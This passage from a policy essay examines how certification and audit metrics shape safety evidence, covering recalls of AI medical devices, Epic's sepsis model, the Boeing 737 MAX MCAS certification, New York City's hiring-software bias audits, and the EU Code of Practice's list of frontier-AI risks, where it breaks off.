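If missing evidence matters, devices cleared without clinical studies should have more problems after they go on sale. Researchers have used recalls, in which a company corrects or withdraws a product, to test this, and the results only partly agree.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices. Those 60 accounted for 182 recall events, counting each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event. About 43 percent of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance year.

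In the raw figures from Ren and colleagues' survey, companies also recalled a smaller share of devices with a clinical study (2.6 percent) than of devices without one (7.8 percent). But they recalled 12.1 percent of devices that combine software with hardware, against 2.1 percent of those that are software alone, and hardware can fail for reasons unrelated to an algorithm. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and many other factors, the link between evidence and recall was weak. For a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems, they estimated a 3.7 percent chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9 percent if it did not, with margins of error that overlap almost entirely.

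Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, so they may have overstated the link. Ren and colleagues may have understated it, because they also adjusted for problems that users reported after sale. If poor testing causes those problems and the problems cause recalls, the adjustment removes part of the effect. The association is probably real but smaller than 2.8 suggests. It does not show that a clinical study would have prevented any particular recall, since a careful company may both run more studies and build better devices.

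*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which supplied Ren and colleagues' device data, found that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical study, but only four of those 13 had details of the study's design.

Recalls are a poor measure of the problem with CAD. Companies recall products that break, give wrong readings or carry the wrong instructions, but they have no reason to recall software that works as designed and helps nobody. This is similar to the difference between malfunctions and misjudgements in cars, and in both cases the routine statistics mostly capture malfunctions.

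### A sepsis model without a certificate

So far, every example has involved a product that needed the FDA's permission. To blame that process for the lack of real-world evidence, one would want to know what companies do without it. The health-records company Epic provides one such case. It sold hospitals a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it without FDA clearance. (Some software that supports clinical decisions falls outside the agency's device rules. The FDA revised its guidance on the subject in January 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*.)

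Wong and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis while producing alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients, as Abulibdeh and colleagues recount. Epic had measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

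Epic's case looks very much like that of CAD. In both, a company reported good accuracy on data it had chosen, hospitals adopted the product widely, and independent researchers found years later that it worked much less well in practice. But Epic was not seeking a certificate, so its engineers can't have neglected testing on the wards in order to satisfy the FDA. Real-world testing is expensive and can produce bad news, and customers evidently bought the model without it. Companies have the same reasons to skip such testing for cleared products.

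The comparison is limited to a single product, one that became famous because it did badly. Although Epic had no certificate, it still had a metric to consider, since a good accuracy figure helps sell software. The case therefore shows that the pattern can arise from ordinary commercial incentives, but not how engineers behave when they have no metric to consider.

The Epic case weakens the strongest version of the causal claim, that companies would have studied patient outcomes if FDA clearance had not directed their effort to reader tests. It suggests that companies might have run almost no outcome trials anyway. A fair test would compare many cleared and uncleared products of the same kind, ideally from the same companies, but none of the surveys of AI devices included uncleared products.

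Clearance could still reduce outcome research indirectly. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors value young companies by regulatory milestones such as clearance, and that insurers often pay for cleared devices whether or not there is evidence of benefit. If hospitals and insurers treat clearance as proof that a device helps patients, a company has less reason to prove it. This is plausible and consistent with the growth of CAD after Medicare raised its payment. But hospitals adopted Epic's model although it had neither clearance nor good outside evidence, so they might not have demanded outcome trials from anyone else.

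Drug companies run expensive controlled trials, with a primary endpoint chosen in advance, because new drugs generally need them for approval. A stricter rule for devices could therefore produce more outcome evidence, even if the current rule has not displaced any. It would also delay useful products, and Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have replaced the tested version of its software by the time a trial ends. Checking how devices perform after sale would avoid some of that delay, but it would not protect the first patients.

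## Aviation: what accident investigators found in the certification record

Official investigators of an airliner crash can read the manufacturer's own safety analysis and compare it with the flight recorder data, whereas researchers who study medical devices mostly have to work from public summaries. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, led to three official American reports on how the aircraft was certified.

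At the FAA's request, specialists from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and the FAA itself reported their findings in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, examined Boeing's hazard analysis in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) after the committee's 18-month inquiry, the longest of the three.

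Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX complied with the regulations. The House Committee saw two crashes of a compliant aircraft as clear evidence that the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed". The Joint Authorities Technical Review was more cautious. Its members doubted whether the aircraft met every rule, including those on stall tests and the flight manual, but also argued that compliance does not ensure safety because rules cannot cover every scenario.

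### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up when the wing meets the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the flight control computer. MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If a sensor on the fuselage showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

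Boeing added MCAS largely to meet a certification requirement. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the MAX might have failed the FAA's handling rules in steep turns at high speed without it. The review team tried such turns in a simulator with MCAS switched off and noted nothing unsafe, although the session was limited. Yet the function added to satisfy this rule could work against the pilots if a sensor gave a false reading. The rule may still be a good one. After Boeing added MCAS for high-speed turns, flight tests showed unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed, and Boeing used MCAS to correct that as well.

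On both accident flights, the left sensor gave a false high reading. The Lion Air crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in six minutes before they lost control. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor, but the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. Recorder data suggest that the power was back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

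### How the hazard class settled the design

Aircraft engineers list the ways a system can fail and classify each failure by its effect. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how thoroughly engineers must check any software involved.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight reduction in safety | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
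| Major | Less control or redundancy, or more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, possibly some deaths | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |

A single fault must also never cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is. Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, so this rule did not apply, and one sensor was acceptable as long as it failed rarely enough. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, it would have needed a second sensor or some other protection.

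For less common flight conditions, Boeing classed the failure as hazardous, with a limit of 1 in 10 million per flight hour. It assumed the aircraft would be in those conditions one-thousandth of the time and multiplied the system's failure rate by that fraction, so a system that failed once in 10,000 hours would pass. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this calculation.

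The "major" classification depended on how Boeing expected pilots to respond. According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabilizer movement, could control the aircraft with the column or the trim switches, and would follow the existing runaway-stabilizer procedure if the movement continued. Boeing's design instructions said to try to remove a hazard or warn of it before relying on the crew. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not followed these instructions for MCAS.

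### Four seconds to respond

Under FAA guidance, test pilots wait before correcting a malfunction, because an airline crew would need time to react. They usually allow one second to notice the problem and three to respond. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, manufacturers seem to have turned this instruction for test flights into a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, or slightly more than one degree in four seconds, which Boeing expected pilots to handle. On the accident flights, the first movement lasted nine or ten seconds, long enough to move the stabilizer about two and a half degrees.

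The team found no studies that supported the four-second figure. The three-second part dates from decades ago, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Several FAA studies found that private pilots could take many seconds, sometimes minutes, to recognise a malfunction and respond. In a 2013 study with a NASA author, airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the event.

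A manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only if that time was less than one second. Boeing could use the figure in the guidance at no cost, or pay for a study to find out whether pilots needed longer. A finding that they did might have meant a more severe hazard class and a more expensive design.

Boeing tested unwanted MCAS activation with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The pilots felt the column grow heavier and could see the trim wheel turning. But a false angle-of-attack reading also shakes the control column to warn of a stall and triggers alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differ. The NTSB found that the simulator tests included none of these effects. Boeing explained that it was studying how pilots respond to unwanted MCAS movement, regardless of the cause. The test was simple and repeatable,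 but it left out much of what made the real failure confusing.

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault and landed safely. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. Boeing was right that pilots could control the failure, but this crew had a third pilot's help, which most crews would not have.

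The effect of several simultaneous alerts was a known problem but hard to measure. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry reported that engineers had no way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design. In 2019, the NTSB thought that better methods probably existed, but certification still did not require them. Part of the difficulty may therefore have persisted because no certificate depended on solving it. A simulator run with all the alerts on could have shown that the four-second assumption was doubtful, even though it would not have given a probability of error.

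### A larger function and an old analysis

Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended the system to low speeds, where the stabilizer must move further to have the same effect. The largest single stabilizer movement rose from 0.6 to about 2.5 degrees. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, described a change from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

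The written safety analysis covered only Revision C of the MCAS requirements, which included only high speeds. Boeing added low speeds in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing saw no need to revise the analysis because it had decided that high speed was the critical case. The NTSB reports that Boeing did ask pilots to reassess the hazard in a simulator after adding low speeds, and that the hazard class stayed the same. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the later versions.

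Boeing also missed the new danger because it analysed only the worst case. Its study of combined failures considered one angle-of-attack sensor that stopped working while the other gave a false reading. That combination was already classified as catastrophic, the highest rating, before MCAS existed, so Boeing did not redo the study when it added MCAS. Redoing it could not have revealed that MCAS had made a less severe failure, a false reading from a single sensor, much more dangerous.

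The rules for modified aircraft had a similar gap. When a manufacturer updates an older design, it must show compliance only for the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. The rule did not cover the angle-of-attack sensors' effect on MCAS, because the sensors were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that the FAA extend the rule to anything that affects a change.

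The FAA was in a poor position to notice these gaps. Its Boeing oversight office had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 people at Boeing did delegated certification work. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing. Descriptions of MCAS were scattered across several documents, some of which Boeing did not update after the 2016 change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

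When some Boeing engineers described their process to the team, they emphasised meeting individual requirements, without necessarily appreciating the safety reasons behind them. This is some of the most direct evidence of crowding out in the case, although the number of people interviewed is unstated. The team also found that the whole process concentrated on many small details, which may leave less opportunity to consider the aircraft as a whole. The FAA had 24 engineers to oversee five Boeing programmes, so time spent on one document left less time for others. Neither finding shows what the engineers would have studied under a different process.

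### Schedule, training and concealment

Other pressures on Boeing had little to do with what the safety analysis measured. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressures and a culture of concealment among the House Committee's main factors. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. Schedule pressure could explain why nobody updated the analysis after March 2016, but it does not explain the four-second allowance, which is decades older than the MAX, or Boeing's other assumptions about pilots, which the company used on all its models.

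Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX after a short course (Level B training), without simulator time. This would save airlines money, and Boeing had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. The training level was a certified metric, because an FAA board decides how much training an aircraft needs. During certification, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft flight crew manual. As a result, the board did not fully understand MCAS and could not properly assess whether pilots needed training on it. This is closer to gaming than to crowding out, because the lower training requirement depended on the board not knowing about a function that might have justified a higher one.

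Concealment is different again, because somebody must have had the information. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a 2012 test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. More than four years before certification, Boeing therefore had a measurement that contradicted its assumption. In 2021, Boeing admitted to federal prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one to stand trial.

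If Boeing had been completely open, the FAA would probably have asked harder questions about a function that relied on one sensor. But it might still have accepted the four-second pilot response, since the figure came from its own guidance. The metric was therefore weak regardless of any concealment, and it made the concealment easier because an optimistic assumption about pilots looked like ordinary practice.

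### What accident reports cannot show

Accident investigators start with a failure and work backwards, so they see the assumptions that failed but not the many that held. Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots on all its models, and none of the three reports compares how often those assumptions were right and wrong. Accident reports also can't show how many crashes certification prevented.

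Hindsight also makes the connection between the sensor and MCAS look more obvious than it was, since the aircraft had a very large number of possible interactions. The 2002 study, the research on slow pilot responses and the 2012 simulator test avoid this problem because they all predate certification. They show that the risk from slow or confused crews was knowable, but they don't show that anyone at Boeing had considered all of this evidence together.

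The scope of an investigation also affects its findings. The FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review to examine certification, so most of its findings concern certification. The NTSB said it did not analyse the pilots' actions in its recommendations, and both reports relied on preliminary accident information. The House Committee considered a wider range of causes. It noted, for example, that a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash, and that the FAA later revoked the certificate of the company that rebuilt the sensor. Better maintenance might have prevented that accident, but the aircraft would still have depended on a single sensor.

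### What DO-178C checks

On the accident flights, the MCAS software did what its designers had specified and pushed the nose down when the angle-of-attack reading passed the threshold. More checking of the code against that specification would not have revealed the danger. The House Committee concluded that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements, but that conclusion concerns the function as a whole.

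The main purpose of DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, is verification, which means checking code against its specification. Software engineers receive requirements from the people designing the aircraft's systems, break them down into more detailed ones and write the code. They must be able to trace each requirement to the code and tests that fulfil it, and trace the code back to a requirement. This helps reviewers find missing features and code that nobody asked for.

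Engineers validate the requirements mainly under a separate standard for aircraft systems, ARP4754A. Boeing chose to follow it on the MAX, but only for the parts of the aircraft it changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found many instances where Boeing's process did not meet the standard's objectives. For example, Boeing recorded some of its assumptions separately from the requirements, so engineers had no obvious way to notice when a design change made an assumption false.

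The computer scientist John Rushby has argued that serious software problems in certified aircraft come mostly from faulty requirements and seldom from code that fails to meet them. Nancy Leveson, who helped carry out the satellite study of MC/DC, has long said much the same about software accidents in general. On this view, the industry spends a great deal on checking code, but the more dangerous mistakes are in the requirements written beforehand.

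Aviation's safety record is some evidence for DO-178C, but it is stronger evidence for the aviation safety system as a whole. In the five years before the Joint Authorities Technical Review, airliners worldwide had one fatal crash for every two and a half to three million flights. In the United States, only one airline passenger had died in an accident in more than ten years. Certification deserves part of the credit, but so do pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control, independent investigation and confidential reporting.

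The critics' evidence, a high share of problems caused by faulty requirements, is also what one would expect if the checks on code work well. Suppose that without the standard, 100 serious problems would come from code and 20 from requirements. If the standard prevents 95 of the coding problems and none of the others, requirements will account for 20 of the remaining 25, or 80 percent. To show crowding out, critics would need evidence that requirements got worse, or improved more slowly, because engineers were busy checking code. The MAX case shows that good code does not protect against a bad requirement, but it does not provide that evidence.

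### Why machine learning does not fit

DO-178C assumes that engineers can write down what the software should do. Suppose a company trains a neural network to find the runway in camera images. The requirement may be only that the network identify the runway, which it learns to do from thousands of labelled pictures. Nobody writes a rule for wet tarmac or low sun, so no line of code traces back to one. The finished network is mostly numbers adjusted during training, and a reviewer cannot tell from them how it will behave.

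Code coverage also stops being useful for neural networks. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100 percent coverage. An engineer could meet the coverage target with one picture of a runway on a clear day.

Missing requirements are still a problem, but they now take the form of missing data. If the training pictures include no snow, the network may fail in snow. Test pictures from the same collection will not reveal this, just as coverage could not reveal the missing clock condition.

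The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with an approach called learning assurance. A company must document where its data came from, show that the data suit the conditions in which the system will operate, and test the neural network on data not used to train it. It must also show that moving the network from the training computers to the aircraft's computer does not degrade its behaviour. Other requirements cover how well engineers and pilots can understand the network's outputs.

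SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out the committee's concerns about existing standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues report its conclusion that traditional methods are not sufficient on their own. The committee's new standard is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) set a publication target of June 2026.

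The committee limited the first edition to levels C and D because its members could not agree on guidance for levels A and B, where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. EASA has said it will initially accept machine learning only below level B. The FAA is proceeding one application at a time. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on a way to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes, a level D function whose advice the pilot can ignore.

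Regulators have thus kept the technology out of the most critical jobs because they cannot yet measure the risk. Carmakers and device companies, by contrast, could often sell a product while such a risk went unmeasured. The regulators' caution may also keep out learned systems that might spot obstacles or casualties that current equipment misses. Bezzecchi and colleagues also warn that if American and European rules differ, companies may have to certify the same system twice and could abandon useful products. Their employers, Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, would benefit from a single process, but certifying twice would still be a real expense.

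The FAA objects that the joint standard concentrates on how a company develops a network and gives too little weight to how the finished network performs. The agency wants measurements such as the expected error, confidence in the output and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. These would be more informative to engineers than code coverage, but they depend heavily on the data. An error rate measured on clear-weather pictures, for example, is a poor guide to performance in snow. A company that had to meet a fixed error rate might concentrate on lowering that figure and look less hard for conditions missing from the data. The FAA also wants to see that the data are complete, which should help if it can find a good way to check.

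European rules are further along but still unfinished. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a draft of its third guidance paper. The draft adds more advanced automation and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

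In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) wrote that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggested that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones. The standards committee plans a separate report on human factors for the end of 2026 and another on reinforcement learning for June 2027, according to EUROCAE.

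## New York City's hiring-software audits: a law built on one ratio

Unlike the aviation regulators, New York City let companies keep using machine learning for important decisions. Under Local Law 144, which the city passed in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, employers could use it to screen job applicants if an independent auditor checked the software for bias every year. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), no other jurisdiction had yet required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

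The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar methods to score, rank or classify candidates, if the result "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. The employer must post a summary of the latest audit and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. An employer may not use the tool without a recent audit, so the audit works much like a certificate. But the law sets no passing score. Under this law, an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

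### How the impact ratio works

Every audit must report impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool selects 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women for interview, the ratio for women is 30/50, or 0.6. Auditors calculate it for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group, and for combinations such as Asian women.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory and deserves a closer look. Local Law 144 does not mention the rule, but it requires the same calculation a federal investigator would make.

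The ratio is easy to compute because the auditor needs to know only who applied and whom the tool selected, not who would have done the job well. For the same reason, it can miss serious errors. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and half of each group are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 45 | 30 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 5 | 20 |
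| Total selected, out of 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Qualified applicants rejected, out of 50 | 5 (10%) | 20 (40%) |

The tool selects half of each group, so the impact ratio is 1.0. Yet it is four times as likely to reject a qualified person in group B as one in group A. This could happen if the tool scores recorded interviews and processes one group's accent well, but its scores for the other group are little better than guesses.

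The ratio can also make a sound tool look bad. If a job requires a licence that 50 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B hold, a tool that selects exactly the licence holders will score 0.6. Under federal law, an employer can defend a low ratio by showing that the criterion is relevant to the job.

Many tools produce a score instead of a decision, so the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of the 100 applicants in each group do so, giving a ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of them come from one group, the ratio of interview rates is 2/18, or 0.11. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) worked through a range of theoretical examples in *Local Law 144* and concluded that the median comparison cannot reliably detect bias. They work for Holistic AI, which sells bias audits, but readers can check the arithmetic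 themselves.

### What the required audit leaves out

The audit does not test validity, meaning whether the tool measures what the job requires. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, treats validity as the central question about any screening device under the Civil Rights Act of 1964. She formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law in the workplace. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a reporter who answered an AI interview app entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. If the app made such errors equally for everyone, its impact ratios would still be perfect.

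The audit also omits age and disability. In 2023 a tutoring company settled an EEOC claim that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. The ratios that Local Law 144 requires would not have exposed this.

These omissions have different causes. Lawmakers could have included age, which is no harder to count than race once an employer records it. Disability is harder to count because it covers many conditions and applicants often have good reason not to disclose one. Validity is even harder to measure because an employer seldom learns how the people it rejected would have performed.

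*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also points out that the city's rules leave open whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process, of which the tool is only one part. An auditor who examines only the tool can see which applicants it ranked highly but not which ones were hired.

### What auditors found when they automated the audit

Some of the most specific criticism comes from Eticas, a company that sells audits. While building software to produce the required audits, its founder and its lead data scientist collected audits that employers had already published. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes the software as a "lite" version of the company's main platform, which measures bias at more stages of hiring. Eticas therefore has a commercial reason to argue that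 the legal minimum is too low.

Eticas first objects that the law lets a company use data from any place and any period, and says some published audits contained population breakdowns that did not look like New York's. Part of this may be legitimate, since Wright and colleagues note that employers using the same vendor's tool may pool their data as long as each contributes its own. But a pooled ratio can hide a problem at one employer. Eticas wants audits to use New York data from the previous 12 months.

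A second problem is that an auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The exception exists because a ratio based on a handful of people is unreliable. In the census figures that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino cite, women of two or more races are 1.8 percent of the city's population and men of two or more races are 1.6 percent. An auditor whose data mirrored the city could omit both groups from the combined analysis, although together they exceed 3 percent. The cut-off is also a poor guide to reliability, since 1.9 percent of 100,000 applicants is 1,900 people, which is enough to calculate a reliable selection rate. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20 percent of impact ratios under this exception, mostly for indigenous groups.

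Finally, auditors depend on whatever data the client gives them. Eticas suggests that regulators run a small share of audited systems themselves, alongside the developer and the auditor, to check that the data match the tool in use. The repeat readings in Gujarat served the same purpose but were easier to arrange, because a technician can measure a chimney's emissions without the plant's data. Employers usually lease their hiring software, and neither they nor their auditors can normally see inside it.

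### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In late 2023, about four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues sent 155 students to look for audits as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer on company websites and job sites. Across 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

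The true rate of compliance could be higher or lower than 5 percent. The students never applied for a job, so they would have missed any notice employers sent only to applicants. They also found the websites confusing and may have overlooked some reports. But the researchers drew their sample from a list that included employers already known to have posted an audit, which probably raised the count. The list also leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate may differ in other parts of the job market.

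A missing report does not prove that an employer broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether it is covered. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law or exempt from it. Of the 26 employers that answered their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

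Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for Groves, Metcalf and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024) said that many hiring tools, possibly most, have ratios below 0.8, according to Wright and colleagues. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer posted a report with two ratios below 0.8 and later took it down, though it may simply have stopped using the tool.

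Employers have a good legal reason to withhold a bad result. A single continuing violation of the city law could cost at most $547,500 over a full year, while a federal discrimination case could cost much more. A published ratio of 0.6 would give plaintiffs their first piece of evidence. The four-fifths rule may therefore act as an unofficial pass mark for publication, even though the city set none.

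This would be a different kind of distortion from the false readings in Gujarat, because every published number could be accurate and the collection as a whole still misleading. It also differs from crowding out, because the employer has measured the bias but withheld the result.

### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In June 2025 its commissioner told the City Council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law when it passed, and had received few complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

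Six months later, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers are complying, especially since applicants may not know that software screened them.

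The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI, also sells audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these involved audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Nobody has established that all 17 were actual violations. All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published audits, so the findings don't cover employers that published none.

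The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised closer reviews of bias audits. It declined to study why there were so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had that power.

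### Narrow audits or missing employers

The law has revealed little about bias in hiring software, either because auditors measured only what the law named or because most employers never took part.

Some evidence supports the first explanation. Most published reports contained little beyond the required rates and ratios, and Eticas built a cut-down product to match the legal specification. But some auditors went further. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes audits for this law that also cover governance and risk assessment, on the grounds that mathematical measures of bias are not enough.

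Narrow audits are evidence of crowding out only if they replaced broader ones. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino argue that measuring the wrong things makes developers spend money on compliance that does not improve their systems. This is plausible, but they give no example of an employer that had tested its tools for validity or disability bias and stopped when the law took effect. Many buyers of cheap audits may not have bought any audit before.

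A bigger reason for the thin record is that most employers are missing from it. Even if each of the 18 employers had done a perfect audit, the public would have learned nothing about the other 373, some of which presumably use such tools. Weak enforcement also makes Local Law 144 a poor test of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which displacement depends on a strong reward for the measured task. A carmaker loses sales if it does badly in a crash test, but an employer that skipped its bias audit had little reason to expect a penalty.

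The two explanations are connected, because employers have a reason to avoid an audit that produces evidence against them. Adding age and disability would make the audit more informative but also riskier to publish. Without better enforcement, the city might get broader audits from even fewer employers.

### A first step, and what changed in 2026

Despite their findings, Wright and colleagues see value in the law. It made some information about hiring tools public, created work for a new profession, and made some employers examine what their software does. One company told them it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. That removes the risk of algorithmic bias there, but it may not reduce discrimination. The human reviewers who take over may be more biased, and nobody has to publish impact ratios for them. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino also call the law an important step, and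 their cheaper product shows that a fixed metric can lower the cost of an audit.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). A biased result can therefore violate the Illinois law, whereas Local Law 144 only requires the employer to measure and disclose it. Burrows writes that the Trump administration is attacking the legal protection against practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. If federal enforcement weakens, employers may have less to fear from publishing a low ratio, but also less reason to correct it.

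New York's department has become more aggressive under Samuel Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission who became commissioner early in 2026. It has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use, although most of the initiatives it describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. For Local Law 144, that would mean looking for employers that have never posted an audit. The department had declined to do this shortly before he arrived.

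## Which risks the rules for frontier AI single out

The new rules for frontier AI models list a few kinds of catastrophe. Unlike New York City's hiring law, which prescribes a calculation, they let each developer decide how to measure the danger and how much of it to accept.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act gives little detail on how to comply, so the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025.

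CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a company that follows the Code gains a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators will assume it complies with the Act. A company that stays out must prove compliance another way, with more paperwork and less legal certainty. When the Code came out, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the French company Mistral supported it, while Meta said it would not sign.

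Every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over the model
- use of the model in cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

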